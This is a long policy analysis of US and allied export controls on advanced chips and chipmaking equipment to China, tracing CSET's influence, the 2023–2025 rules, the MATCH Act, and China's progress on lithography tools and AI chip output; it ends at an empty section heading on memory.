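The controls on fabs resemble Khan's option 1B, the plan in case the Dutch did not take part. BIS based its restrictions on which fab would receive the tools, as Khan had proposed for tools that work at several nodes. BIS listed different tools than Khan had suggested, but this made little difference at advanced fabs, where the rule restricted every American item.

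BIS went beyond Khan's plan in some areas. He had wanted to control the most important parts of EUV machines, while BIS restricted American supplies for all kinds of Chinese chipmaking tools. He had proposed strict controls on technical data, partly to keep foreign engineers from servicing machines in China, but BIS restricted American engineers directly. BIS also set limits for both main kinds of memory, although CSET had not treated memory as a lasting chokepoint.

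The countrywide ban on advanced chips departs most from CSET's advice. A government that bans all sales of a chip to China gives up the bargaining power that Khan had hoped to gain from China's dependence on imports, at least until it is willing to trade access for something. The ban also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, a risk Khan had cited in arguing for continued sales. It did less damage to American companies than this difference in principle might suggest. Varas and Varadarajan's forecast of heavy losses assumed a ban on every kind of chip, but the October threshold covered only the most powerful data-centre chips and did not affect sales of chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

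The controls also came in a different order from the one CSET had advised. CSET wanted controls on tools first, so that China could not respond to a chip ban by equipping its own fabs. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the American strategy as blocking chips first, then the tools to make them, and finally the components of those tools. BIS restricted chips and American tools in the same month, but Chinese fabs could still buy ArF immersion machines from ASML and Nikon until the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023. In the meantime, China faced restrictions on chips but could still buy some of the tools to make its own, which was close to the situation Flynn had warned against.

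Acting alone was less of a problem for chips than for tools. The foreign direct product rule could cover TSMC and Samsung, which needed American equipment, whether or not their governments agreed. The United States had less leverage over foreign toolmakers. BIS called the controls on chips "unilateral" and promised to replace them if an international group adopted similar ones. According to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*, officials felt national security required them to act at once, while still negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, was confident a deal would follow.

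The October rule did not stop Chinese buyers from renting restricted chips. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) notes that within months the press had reported that a Chinese organisation had gained access to controlled chips through a cloud provider. One reason for the gap may be the question of legal authority, which Khan had left open.

### Did CSET influence the policy?

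The similarities do not prove that CSET influenced the rule, since officials with the same facts might have reached the same conclusions on their own. In explaining the rule, BIS cited its own earlier Entity List decisions and the intelligence agencies' 2021 threat assessment, but no think tank. Press coverage is also weak evidence. Nikkei Asia's *U.S. Tightens Chip Export Rules to China, Hitting Nvidia and AMD* mentioned CSET's findings on the Chinese military, but that shows only what a journalist had read. CSET's own round-up of its press coverage quotes a writer who credited its analysts with changing how people thought about chips before the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American factories, but did not credit them with the export controls.

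The careers of the people involved are stronger evidence. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, a WIRED feature, describes a breakfast at which two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, told Estevez that they were planning something big and would need his help. The government announced the controls about six months later. Matheny had been CSET's first director, so at least one of the policy's main sponsors knew CSET's argument from having run the center. Khan had worked on technology at the National Security Council since April 2021.

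But several offices shaped the final rule. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored rule. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination in dealing with the bureaucracy were central to getting the rule done. Without drafts or internal memos, nobody outside the government can tell which provisions came from whom.

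The policy also had sources that owed little to CSET. BIS had put Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List in 2015, four years before CSET published anything on chips, and the October rule tightened controls on the same centres. The US government had already tested its control over foreign foundries through the Huawei rules of 2020, and had tied export licences to a process node when it listed SMIC. In early September 2022, five weeks before the October rule, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the government had restricted sales of their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* treats this as a first, partial disclosure of the October policy.

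The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress set up and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, was another source. In its 2021 final report, it recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The commission gave the idea much more political weight than a university research centre could, but it was not fully independent of CSET because Matheny was a member.

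On this evidence, CSET probably helped to shape the controls on chipmaking, where its research was most detailed and its advice most closely matches the rules. The case that it helped to shape the ban on chips is much weaker, because Khan and *Silicon Twist* had both advised against one. Officials may have accepted CSET's finding that screening buyers did not work and decided on a ban themselves. Khan or Matheny may also have changed their minds once in government.

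### Denying the military or holding China back

For years American officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim, saying that in such technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), written by a law firm for its clients, described the October rules as part of a new policy of "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed.

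The two aims lead to different rules. A government that wants to stay two generations ahead relaxes its controls as its own industry advances, so China advances too but stays the same distance behind. The October rule set fixed limits, such as 14 nm and a score of 4,800, with no provision for loosening them. If the limits hold, the gap widens each time TSMC or Nvidia improves its products. In this respect Sullivan went further than the National Security Commission had and was closer to Khan, who had expected controls on tools to stop China's advanced capacity from growing at all.

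BIS nevertheless justified the rule entirely by citing military uses and human rights abuses. Both descriptions are partly right. The rule left Chinese companies free to buy and make older chips, which most of the economy uses, so it was not an attempt to hold back Chinese industry as a whole. But within advanced computing, it treated a missile laboratory and a company training a chatbot almost the same. CSET's evidence about intermediaries explains why officials might have thought they had no choice.

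Many observers saw the October 2022 controls as a turning point. *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022) reported that experts thought they were the broadest export controls in a decade and reached much further than the measures against Huawei. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) said the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make chips. One analyst called them an act of war, according to *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025).

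The main practical criticism was that the United States had acted alone. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) called the policy a "risky gamble" and urged officials to get other producing countries to adopt matching controls, especially where foreign companies could most easily replace American suppliers. Khan had made the same point two years earlier.

In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) conceded that the policy had flaws but argued that the administration had got its scope, scale and timing right. Kevin Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama and was by then a senior fellow at CSET, so at least one person there supported the rule even though it went beyond what CSET had published.

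Another objection was that the controls would push China to build its own industry faster. Fedasiuk had already answered this in the summer of 2022, when he said that China was spending so much on chips that its effort was "dialed up to 11" on a scale of ten. Chhabra later made a related argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, tracing China's drive for self-reliance to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company. These replies are convincing about the Chinese government's intentions and spending, but they do not cover the controls' effect on customers, which was to send buyers who had preferred foreign products to Chinese suppliers.

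Even within the administration, people disagreed about what the controls could achieve. Near the end of Biden's term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS, said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that export controls were only "speed bumps", according to WIRED.

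## Controlling chipmaking equipment with allies

Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and only three of them are American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The other two are ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bipartisan US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from all five for a report in October 2025.

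The United States has almost no lithography equipment of its own to withhold, because the Dutch firm ASML has about 83 per cent of the market and its main rivals are Japanese. American firms are strong in etching, deposition and cleaning, but Japan's Tokyo Electron sells competing machines. If Lam Research, an American firm, stops supplying a Chinese fab, the fab can often buy from Tokyo Electron instead, so Lam loses the sale with little effect on the fab.

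### Factories outside the United States

An American company can also avoid some American controls by shipping from a factory abroad. In CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, Barbe and Hunt reported that Applied Materials already did half of its manufacturing in Singapore, and that KLA and Lam had made large investments in foreign plants. The main reasons were acquisitions of foreign firms, a desire to be closer to customers in East Asia and the search for engineers there. But the companies were watching export controls closely, and Barbe and Hunt feared that more unilateral rules would push more production out of the United States.

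The foreign direct product rule can reach those foreign factories. Barbe and Hunt expected it to work in the short run but warned that it gives manufacturers a reason to design American technology out of their products. Like Khan, they advised against unilateral controls on tools and wanted a small group of allies to act together.

Production did shift out of the United States. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (November 2024), Gregory Allen compared the three American firms' equipment sales in China with all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, when roughly two-thirds of the equipment these firms sold to China came from other countries. Industry sources told Allen that much of the change began as a legal way to avoid the controls. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that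 a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California, but apparently not those from Israel and Singapore.

There is also evidence that Chinese buyers were removing American suppliers from their supply chains. The memory chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to do this in 2019, when no significant American control applied to it. More than 800 staff from YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time. Chinese customers later began telling toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains. Fear of future controls was enough to start this shift, so CSET's advice to avoid unilateral rules probably came too late to prevent it.

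### The rules from 2023 to 2025

The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own countrywide controls in 2023, after American lobbying. The Dutch controls covered ASML's three best ArF immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. In October 2023 the United States added a licence requirement for two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, but only for sales to advanced fabs. Other fabs use these models to make 28 nm chips.

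In December 2024 BIS extended American controls to chipmaking tools made in countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, even if the manufacturer was a subsidiary of an American, Dutch or Japanese company. The rule covers tools containing a chip made with American technology, as almost all complex machines do. Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia, so the rule closed much of the route that Barbe and Hunt had described. But BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which left the toolmakers with different obligations.

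| Sale to China | American toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used only for advanced chips, to any fab | US licence | Dutch or Japanese licence, under similar lists |
| Tools that work at many nodes, to advanced or listed fabs | US licence | Licence for some specified tools |
| The same tools, to other fabs | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | US licence | No equally broad restriction |

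### Buying before the rules took effect

Negotiating with allies takes time, and Chinese fabs used that time to buy equipment. The committee's data show China's share of ASML's annual lithography sales, by number of machines. Dry machines are older DUV models without the layer of water that immersion machines use to print finer patterns.

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
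| ArF immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's revenue in 2024 was lower, at 36 per cent, because ASML sells its expensive EUV machines only to other countries.

After the Dutch controls took effect, Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Orders for the less advanced 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese fabs can make 7 nm chips with the 1980i, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield.

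Allen thinks fabs were stockpiling in case of stricter controls. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests that many machines were still waiting to be installed. Some toolmakers instead told the committee that they had filled old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023. That may account for some of the growth, but not for the sharp rise in orders for a model just below the Dutch limit.

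### Diversion between fabs

Khan thought an older Chinese fab was unlikely to pass its tools on to an advanced one. The committee suspects that fabs are diverting the 1980i in this way, but it does not document a case.

Chinese companies found it easier to buy the tools through a different company. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, Huawei has used sprawling networks of affiliates to get older immersion machines despite controls on particular buyers. A new company can legally buy a machine and install it in its own fab, so nobody has to move it afterward.

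Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies on a US restricted list at the time fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies on such a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee infers that new fabs, not yet on any list, were taking over from restricted ones. It points to SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which it links to Huawei and which BIS listed only in December 2024. The committee did not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

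Khan's narrow prediction has therefore held up so far, at least judging by public evidence. But it was a poor guide to how well controls on particular fabs would work. Khan had suggested inspections as a precaution, which American officials can carry out only with the Chinese government's permission.

BIS also approved many sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22; the rest were pending or returned without a decision. BIS approved 39 of another toolmaker's 66 applications and refused five. The tools were very likely for older chips, but by 2023 SMIC was also making 7 nm chips for Huawei. Khan had suggested refusing licences to any company that also owned an advanced fab, which would have ruled out these sales.

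### Servicing, components and foreign-owned fabs

Stockpiled machines are useful only as long as someone can maintain them. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has matched the American limits on servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. ASML, which has a repair centre in China, applied in 2023 and 2024 for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had not approved any of the applications the committee saw. But most of ASML's exports come from the Netherlands and do not need American approval.

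Continued servicing weakens one of CSET's more ambitious forecasts, that China's advanced capacity might shrink as its imported machines wore out. Servicing and upgrades are also a large business for ASML, bringing in €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of its sales, though only part of that came from China.

Components are another gap. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from other companies. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for all its lenses and mirrors, and says it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply them for a long time. Chinese toolmakers need comparable parts. The October 2022 rule restricted American supplies to them, but they could still look for parts in other countries. In 2021 CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* recommended that the government prioritize identifying which components were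 chokepoints. Four years later the committee was still urging BIS to ask the industry which ones mattered most.

Governments deliberately left a gap in the controls for fabs in China that belong to companies from allied countries. In 2023 BIS gave the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to import American tools for their Chinese plants. It replaced that permission with annual approvals at the end of 2025. The US government can now limit upgrades each year, but the companies have to plan expensive factories without knowing whether they will get tools the following year.

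Chinese state-owned companies account for the growth in tool sales to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) puts the five toolmakers' sales to these companies at $9.5 billion in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. Sales to all other buyers in China, including foreign-owned fabs, fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion.

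### What happened to toolmakers' sales

Together, the five companies earned $38 billion in China in their 2024 financial years, up 66 per cent from about $23 billion in 2022. China's share of their total revenue rose from about 25 to 39 per cent. In 2024 it ranged from 36 per cent at ASML and Applied Materials to 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron.

The committee's figures stop in early 2025, but ASML's later results suggest that the boom was fading. According to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, ASML's sales in China were €9.52 billion in 2025, or 29 per cent of its total sales. ASML expected the share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

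Toolmakers did not lose the two years of sales that Khan had estimated, but governments never imposed the controls the estimate assumed, so the outcome is not a fair test of it. Chinese fabs could still buy most tools, and they bought far more of them.

ASML's 2025 figures are a slightly better test of whether demand elsewhere can replace Chinese demand. Its revenue from new machines rose from €21.8 billion in 2024 to about €24.5 billion in 2025, as other customers more than made up for China's falling share of total sales. But China's share probably fell partly because its fabs had already stockpiled machines, and the other customers may not have been building fabs to replace Chinese ones.

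### Did American firms lose their market?

Total sales can grow while American firms lose ground to competitors. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, argued that unilateral controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools. Chinese fabs no longer trusted American suppliers and were switching to Chinese, Japanese and European ones. The paper argued that the lost revenue would leave American firms with less to spend on research and eventually threaten their technological lead. Two toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study.

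The committee, which wanted stricter controls, found some support for this argument. The three American firms' sales to companies on a US restricted list at the time fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. According to an endnote in the committee's report, however, the American sales stayed roughly level, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

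The $4 billion in foreign sales overstates what American firms could have lost to foreign competitors, because most of it was ASML's and American firms do not make competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better guide to what they could have lost to a foreign rival at restricted fabs, though Tokyo Electron would have made some of those sales anyway. That amount is small compared with the five companies' $38 billion in sales in China.

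Allen replied, also in a CSIS publication, that American toolmakers' revenue had grown faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. This is strong evidence against the claim that the controls had already done severe damage, but weaker evidence about the future, because Allen attributes much of the growth to stockpiling. A fab that buys several years' worth of tools early will buy fewer later and may use the time to find other suppliers.

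Both CSIS studies conclude that the drawbacks of unilateral controls outweigh the benefits. Reinsch and colleagues wanted the United States to limit new unilateral rules and offer allies incentives to join. Allen argued that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones, since they still drive production abroad and encourage Chinese investment, but few of the benefits.

### The MATCH Act

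In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill to make allied controls match American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original version would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five restricted Chinese companies and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules.

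The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. A substitute text for that committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would work as follows:

- Within 90 days, officials review which tools are "key chokepoints" and which Chinese fabs make advanced chips. One question is whether China or another country of concern already makes a comparable tool in large numbers.
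- The government asks allies to control those tools for all of China, refuse nearly all sales to the advanced fabs and require licences for servicing there.
- If an ally has not done so after 240 days, the United States applies its own controls to that country's exports. It can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
- The United States can lift those controls if the ally adopts its own, and must restore them if the ally later weakens them.
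- The law expires after five years.

The review would also consider components such as lasers, optics and the light sources for DUV machines. The bill would therefore cover most of the gaps in the existing rules. Its test for a chokepoint is close to Khan's condition that governments control only what China cannot make. The deadline would give Chinese fabs another eight months to stockpile, a risk acknowledged in the text.

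The bill departs from CSET's advice on how to secure allied cooperation because it would impose controls on any ally that did not adopt them in time. The threat might produce a quicker deal, but it would give European and Japanese toolmakers a strong reason to remove American parts from their machines.

In July supporters moved to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and European opposition grew during the autumn. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between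 allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year. He still expected enough support in Congress for continued restrictions on China.

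## China's progress in making its own tools and AI chips

Controls on chipmaking tools remain effective only until Chinese companies can build good replacements. In CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (March 2021), Hunt, Khan and Peterson examined what would determine how soon that could happen. They found that China was seriously weak in almost every kind of tool, especially lithography and inspection, but thought its money and political will might still allow it to catch up. Two months earlier, Khan had estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop EUV lithography.

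### What could speed China up

Hunt and colleagues identified five things that would help Chinese toolmakers: foreign components, subsidies, copied designs, engineers returning from abroad and cooperation from Chinese fabs.

A Chinese toolmaker that can import a lens or a laser saves years of work. Khan wanted the allies to control the key parts of EUV machines. Hunt and colleagues wanted the same, and also controls on the light sources for ArF immersion machines. Chinese companies have continued to get foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays *Financial Times* reporting that China's leading immersion machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

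Hunt and colleagues expected the Chinese government to offer toolmakers billions of dollars over five years, probably more than they could use efficiently. The third phase of China's main chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole industry. But American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay sharply critical of the US controls, notes that the fund has been slow to pay out because earlier corruption scandals have made officials cautious.

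Khan had already called a lack of know-how China's main obstacle. In 2021 about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few went home, but those who did often got top jobs. In a CSET survey that year, seven industry experts rated know-how about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and machines to take apart. The experts seem to have been right. The AI Futures Project's June 2026 study, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, quotes people in China's EUV programme who said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. The programme also has about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineering components, and pays bonuses to those who reassemble them.

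A new tool needs years of testing in a working fab before anyone can rely on it for mass production, and in 2021 Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to help. Hunt and colleagues recommended controls on advanced tools, partly to stop Chinese engineers from copying them. Such controls would push Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers, but they would also hold back the fabs, making them less useful as testing partners.

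Stanciuc reports that Huawei now invests in companies that supply lithography equipment and helps get their machines into fabs, including SMIC's. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein described this as "a project management role".

### Gains outside lithography

In July 2025 CSET published a review of toolmakers' world market shares, based mainly on revenue the companies report to the research firm TechInsights. The table shows Chinese companies' shares.

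| Type of tool | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers for simple chips | About 45% | 69% |
| Dry etching | About 2% | 11% |
| Physical vapour deposition | About 1% | 10% |
| All etching and cleaning | Under 3% | Almost 9% |
| All deposition | 2% | 7% |
| All lithography | Almost unchanged | At most 4% |

Chinese companies did best in tools with modest technical barriers. Most of the growth in etching and deposition came from three companies, NAURA, AMEC and Piotech. American companies still had 59 per cent of the market for dry etching and 86 per cent for physical vapour deposition. In atomic layer deposition, which builds the extremely thin films that the most advanced chips need, China had less than 1 per cent of the market and made no gain.

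The Chinese company SMEE had only about 4 per cent of the market for i-line lithography machines, an old type that fabs use to make old kinds of chip. CSET concluded that lithography was still the critical chokepoint.

Market share is a poor measure of what a company can do because, as CSET warns, it lags behind innovation and reveals little about particular capabilities. The data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, so they could miss some of the toolmaking around Huawei. CSET also assigns companies to countries by ownership. China tied with Japan for first place in dry stripping tools, which remove photoresist, largely because a Beijing investment company had bought the US-based toolmaker Mattson in 2016. The market for these tools was worth only about $300 million, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

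The figures also do not show where companies sold their tools. In his CSIS study, Allen found that Chinese companies supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China. If they sold almost everything at home, Chinese fabs must have bought about a third of the world's tools. A Chinese toolmaker's world share therefore rises when Chinese fabs expand faster than others, even if the toolmaker takes no business from foreign rivals.

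That probably explains only some of the growth. China's share of the five biggest foreign toolmakers' revenue grew by just over half between 2022 and 2024, while Chinese companies roughly tripled their share of etching and deposition in five years.

### Chinese immersion machines

China began producing its own ArF immersion machines in 2026, in very small numbers. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company has taken over teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the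 five machines planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

SMEE promised an immersion machine for 28 nm chips by 2021 or 2022, and Khan and colleagues had good reason to doubt it. According to American Affairs, SMIC received the first Chinese machine of this kind in the summer of 2025, about three years late.

A machine must also work reliably after it is delivered. Reuters's anonymous source said that Aishengna's machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said that a machine should be judged over thousands of runs on how many wafers it processes, how often it breaks down and how precisely it lines up each layer with the one below. *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes the technology consultant Paul Triolo, who said that building a commercially viable machine that runs day and night for a whole year is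 "very difficult".

### The EUV prototype

EUV machines are even harder to build. They use light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for an ArF machine. Glass absorbs this light, so EUV machines direct it with mirrors instead of lenses, and they have to work in a vacuum. ASML's machines make the light by firing lasers at droplets of tin. American Affairs points out that engineers could reuse much of an older machine's wafer handling, moving stages and software in an EUV machine, but little of its optics.

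In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) added that former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype could reportedly produce EUV light but had not made working chips. According to American Affairs, the claim that it could produce EUV light is very likely true, but there is no known independent proof.

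In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is still three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that 15 watts is far below what a commercial machine needs, and that experts doubt China can develop a viable one within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, thinks such announcements may be partly an attempt to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls are pointless.

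Even with a good EUV machine, a fab would still need photoresists that react well to EUV light, nearly flawless photomasks, and mask writers, the machines that draw the patterns on those masks. American Affairs names an Intel subsidiary and the Japanese company NuFlare as the main suppliers of mask writers and finds no Chinese company with a proven equivalent.

The AI Futures Project based its forecast of how long this might take on ASML's history. It counted the years between an early step and commercial production in ASML's case, then added them to the date when China took a similar step.

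| Goal | Starting point in China | Years added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines for 7 nm chips | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| | 28 nm prototype, 2025 | 8–11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | National industrial plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| | Larger effort around Huawei, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| | EUV prototype, 2025 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |

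Both goals require large-scale commercial use, so the five machines of 2026 do not meet the first. Other forecasts sound more optimistic partly because they predict milestones that are easier to reach. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines in China by 2030, but ASML had machines that fit that description from 2006 until 2019.

The method relies on the experience of one company, ASML. Chinese engineers can skip some of ASML's mistakes, such as its attempt to make EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin. They also have state funding, and AI could help with software and simulation. But ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led their fields. Chinese companies have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresists used with DUV machines, and have barely begun research on those for EUV.

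American Affairs describes a best case in which Huawei and its partners make small numbers of chips with EUV in 2027, but calls it speculative. Commercial-scale production that year would prove Khan's estimate of at least a decade wrong. The evidence so far fits the estimate, but the decade does not end until 2031.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with ArF immersion lithography machines from ASML. It patterns the same layer several times to get features much finer than a single exposure can print.

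In one common method, the fab prints a row of lines, coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. Removing the original lines leaves two thin strips in place of each, at half the original spacing. Repeating the process gives four strips for each original line, so engineers call it quadruple patterning. Fabs can also expose a layer several times through different photomasks, shifting the pattern slightly each time. The number in a node's name no longer matches any single measurement on the chip, and the patterns on a 7 nm chip are coarse enough for these methods to work. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018.

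Each extra round of patterning takes time and lowers yield, because it adds several steps of deposition, etching and cleaning, each of which can damage the chip or misalign a pattern. If every patterning step left 99 per cent of the chips intact, for example, about 82 per cent would survive 20 steps, but only about 45 per cent would survive 80. EUV machines avoid much of this delay and loss because they can print fine patterns in fewer exposures.

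Large chips have the lowest yields, since a bigger area is more likely to contain a flaw. A wafer has room for about 60 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and American Affairs reports that fewer than ten of them usually work. Huawei can make the chip smaller to improve the yield, but then each chip does less computing.

Repeated patterning also relies heavily on etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies have made the most progress. That progress helps SMIC make better use of imported lithography machines, but it does not bring China closer to building its own.

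SMIC has had less success beyond 7 nm. A trade publication claimed in December 2025 that SMIC had begun volume production of N+3, a 5 nm-class process. In early 2026, American Affairs reported no clear evidence of this from product teardowns, and in June the AI Futures Project wrote that SMIC had apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm. By then TSMC was producing 2 nm chips.

### Did anyone cut China off?

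In 2019 Khan expected that without imported lithography machines and other advanced tools, Chinese fabs would eventually be unable to make anything better than 90 nm chips. SMIC's 7 nm chips don't refute this prediction, because governments never imposed the cut-off it assumed. They withheld EUV machines completely, but China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and in mid-2026 it could still buy one of ASML's immersion models.

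In practice, the lithography controls were closer to the 5 nm threshold that Khan had kept as a last resort. They left China able to make 7 nm chips, as Khan had expected.

Khan's 90 nm forecast also assumed that imported machines would wear out, but ASML still services many of them. An expert quoted in CNAS (2025) says that ASML has to service its machines about every six months. CNAS thinks that without this servicing, China's immersion machines would deteriorate significantly within a year.

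A complete cut-off might no longer push China back to 90 nm, because Aishengna could supply some replacements. But the 20 machines it plans for 2027 would be less capable than ASML's, and fewer than half of the 45 DUV machines a year that China imported between 2021 and 2024.

### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. IAPS expects Chinese fabs to make only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend line made up about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. This higher figure may include chips that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei.

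American Affairs cites a much larger figure, an upper bound of 3 million Chinese AI chips a year:

100,000 wafers × 30 working chips per wafer = 3 million chips

The figure of 3 million chips assumes 100,000 wafers and 30 working chips per wafer, and neither number is reliable. The essay estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm chips and better at about 70,000 wafers a month, and projects that China's total will approach 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. If so, 100,000 wafers is about one month's production, and 3 million chips is not an upper bound. But 30 working chips per wafer is three times the yield that the same essay reports. At ten working chips per wafer, 3 million chips would take three months of the country's projected capacity.

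Chinese fabs also supply other customers. Huawei needs phone processors, and smaller Chinese AI chip designers are competing for SMIC's remaining capacity because US rules prevent them from using TSMC. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate AI chip output from SMIC's capacity without knowing how it divides its wafers.

Most of SMIC's fabs make older chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that SMIC's total capacity in September 2026 was equivalent to about 1.12 million 200 mm wafers a month, or roughly 500,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use. That would make its advanced capacity about a seventh of the total. A telecoms analyst quoted in the article still called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck.

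### The memory bottleneck

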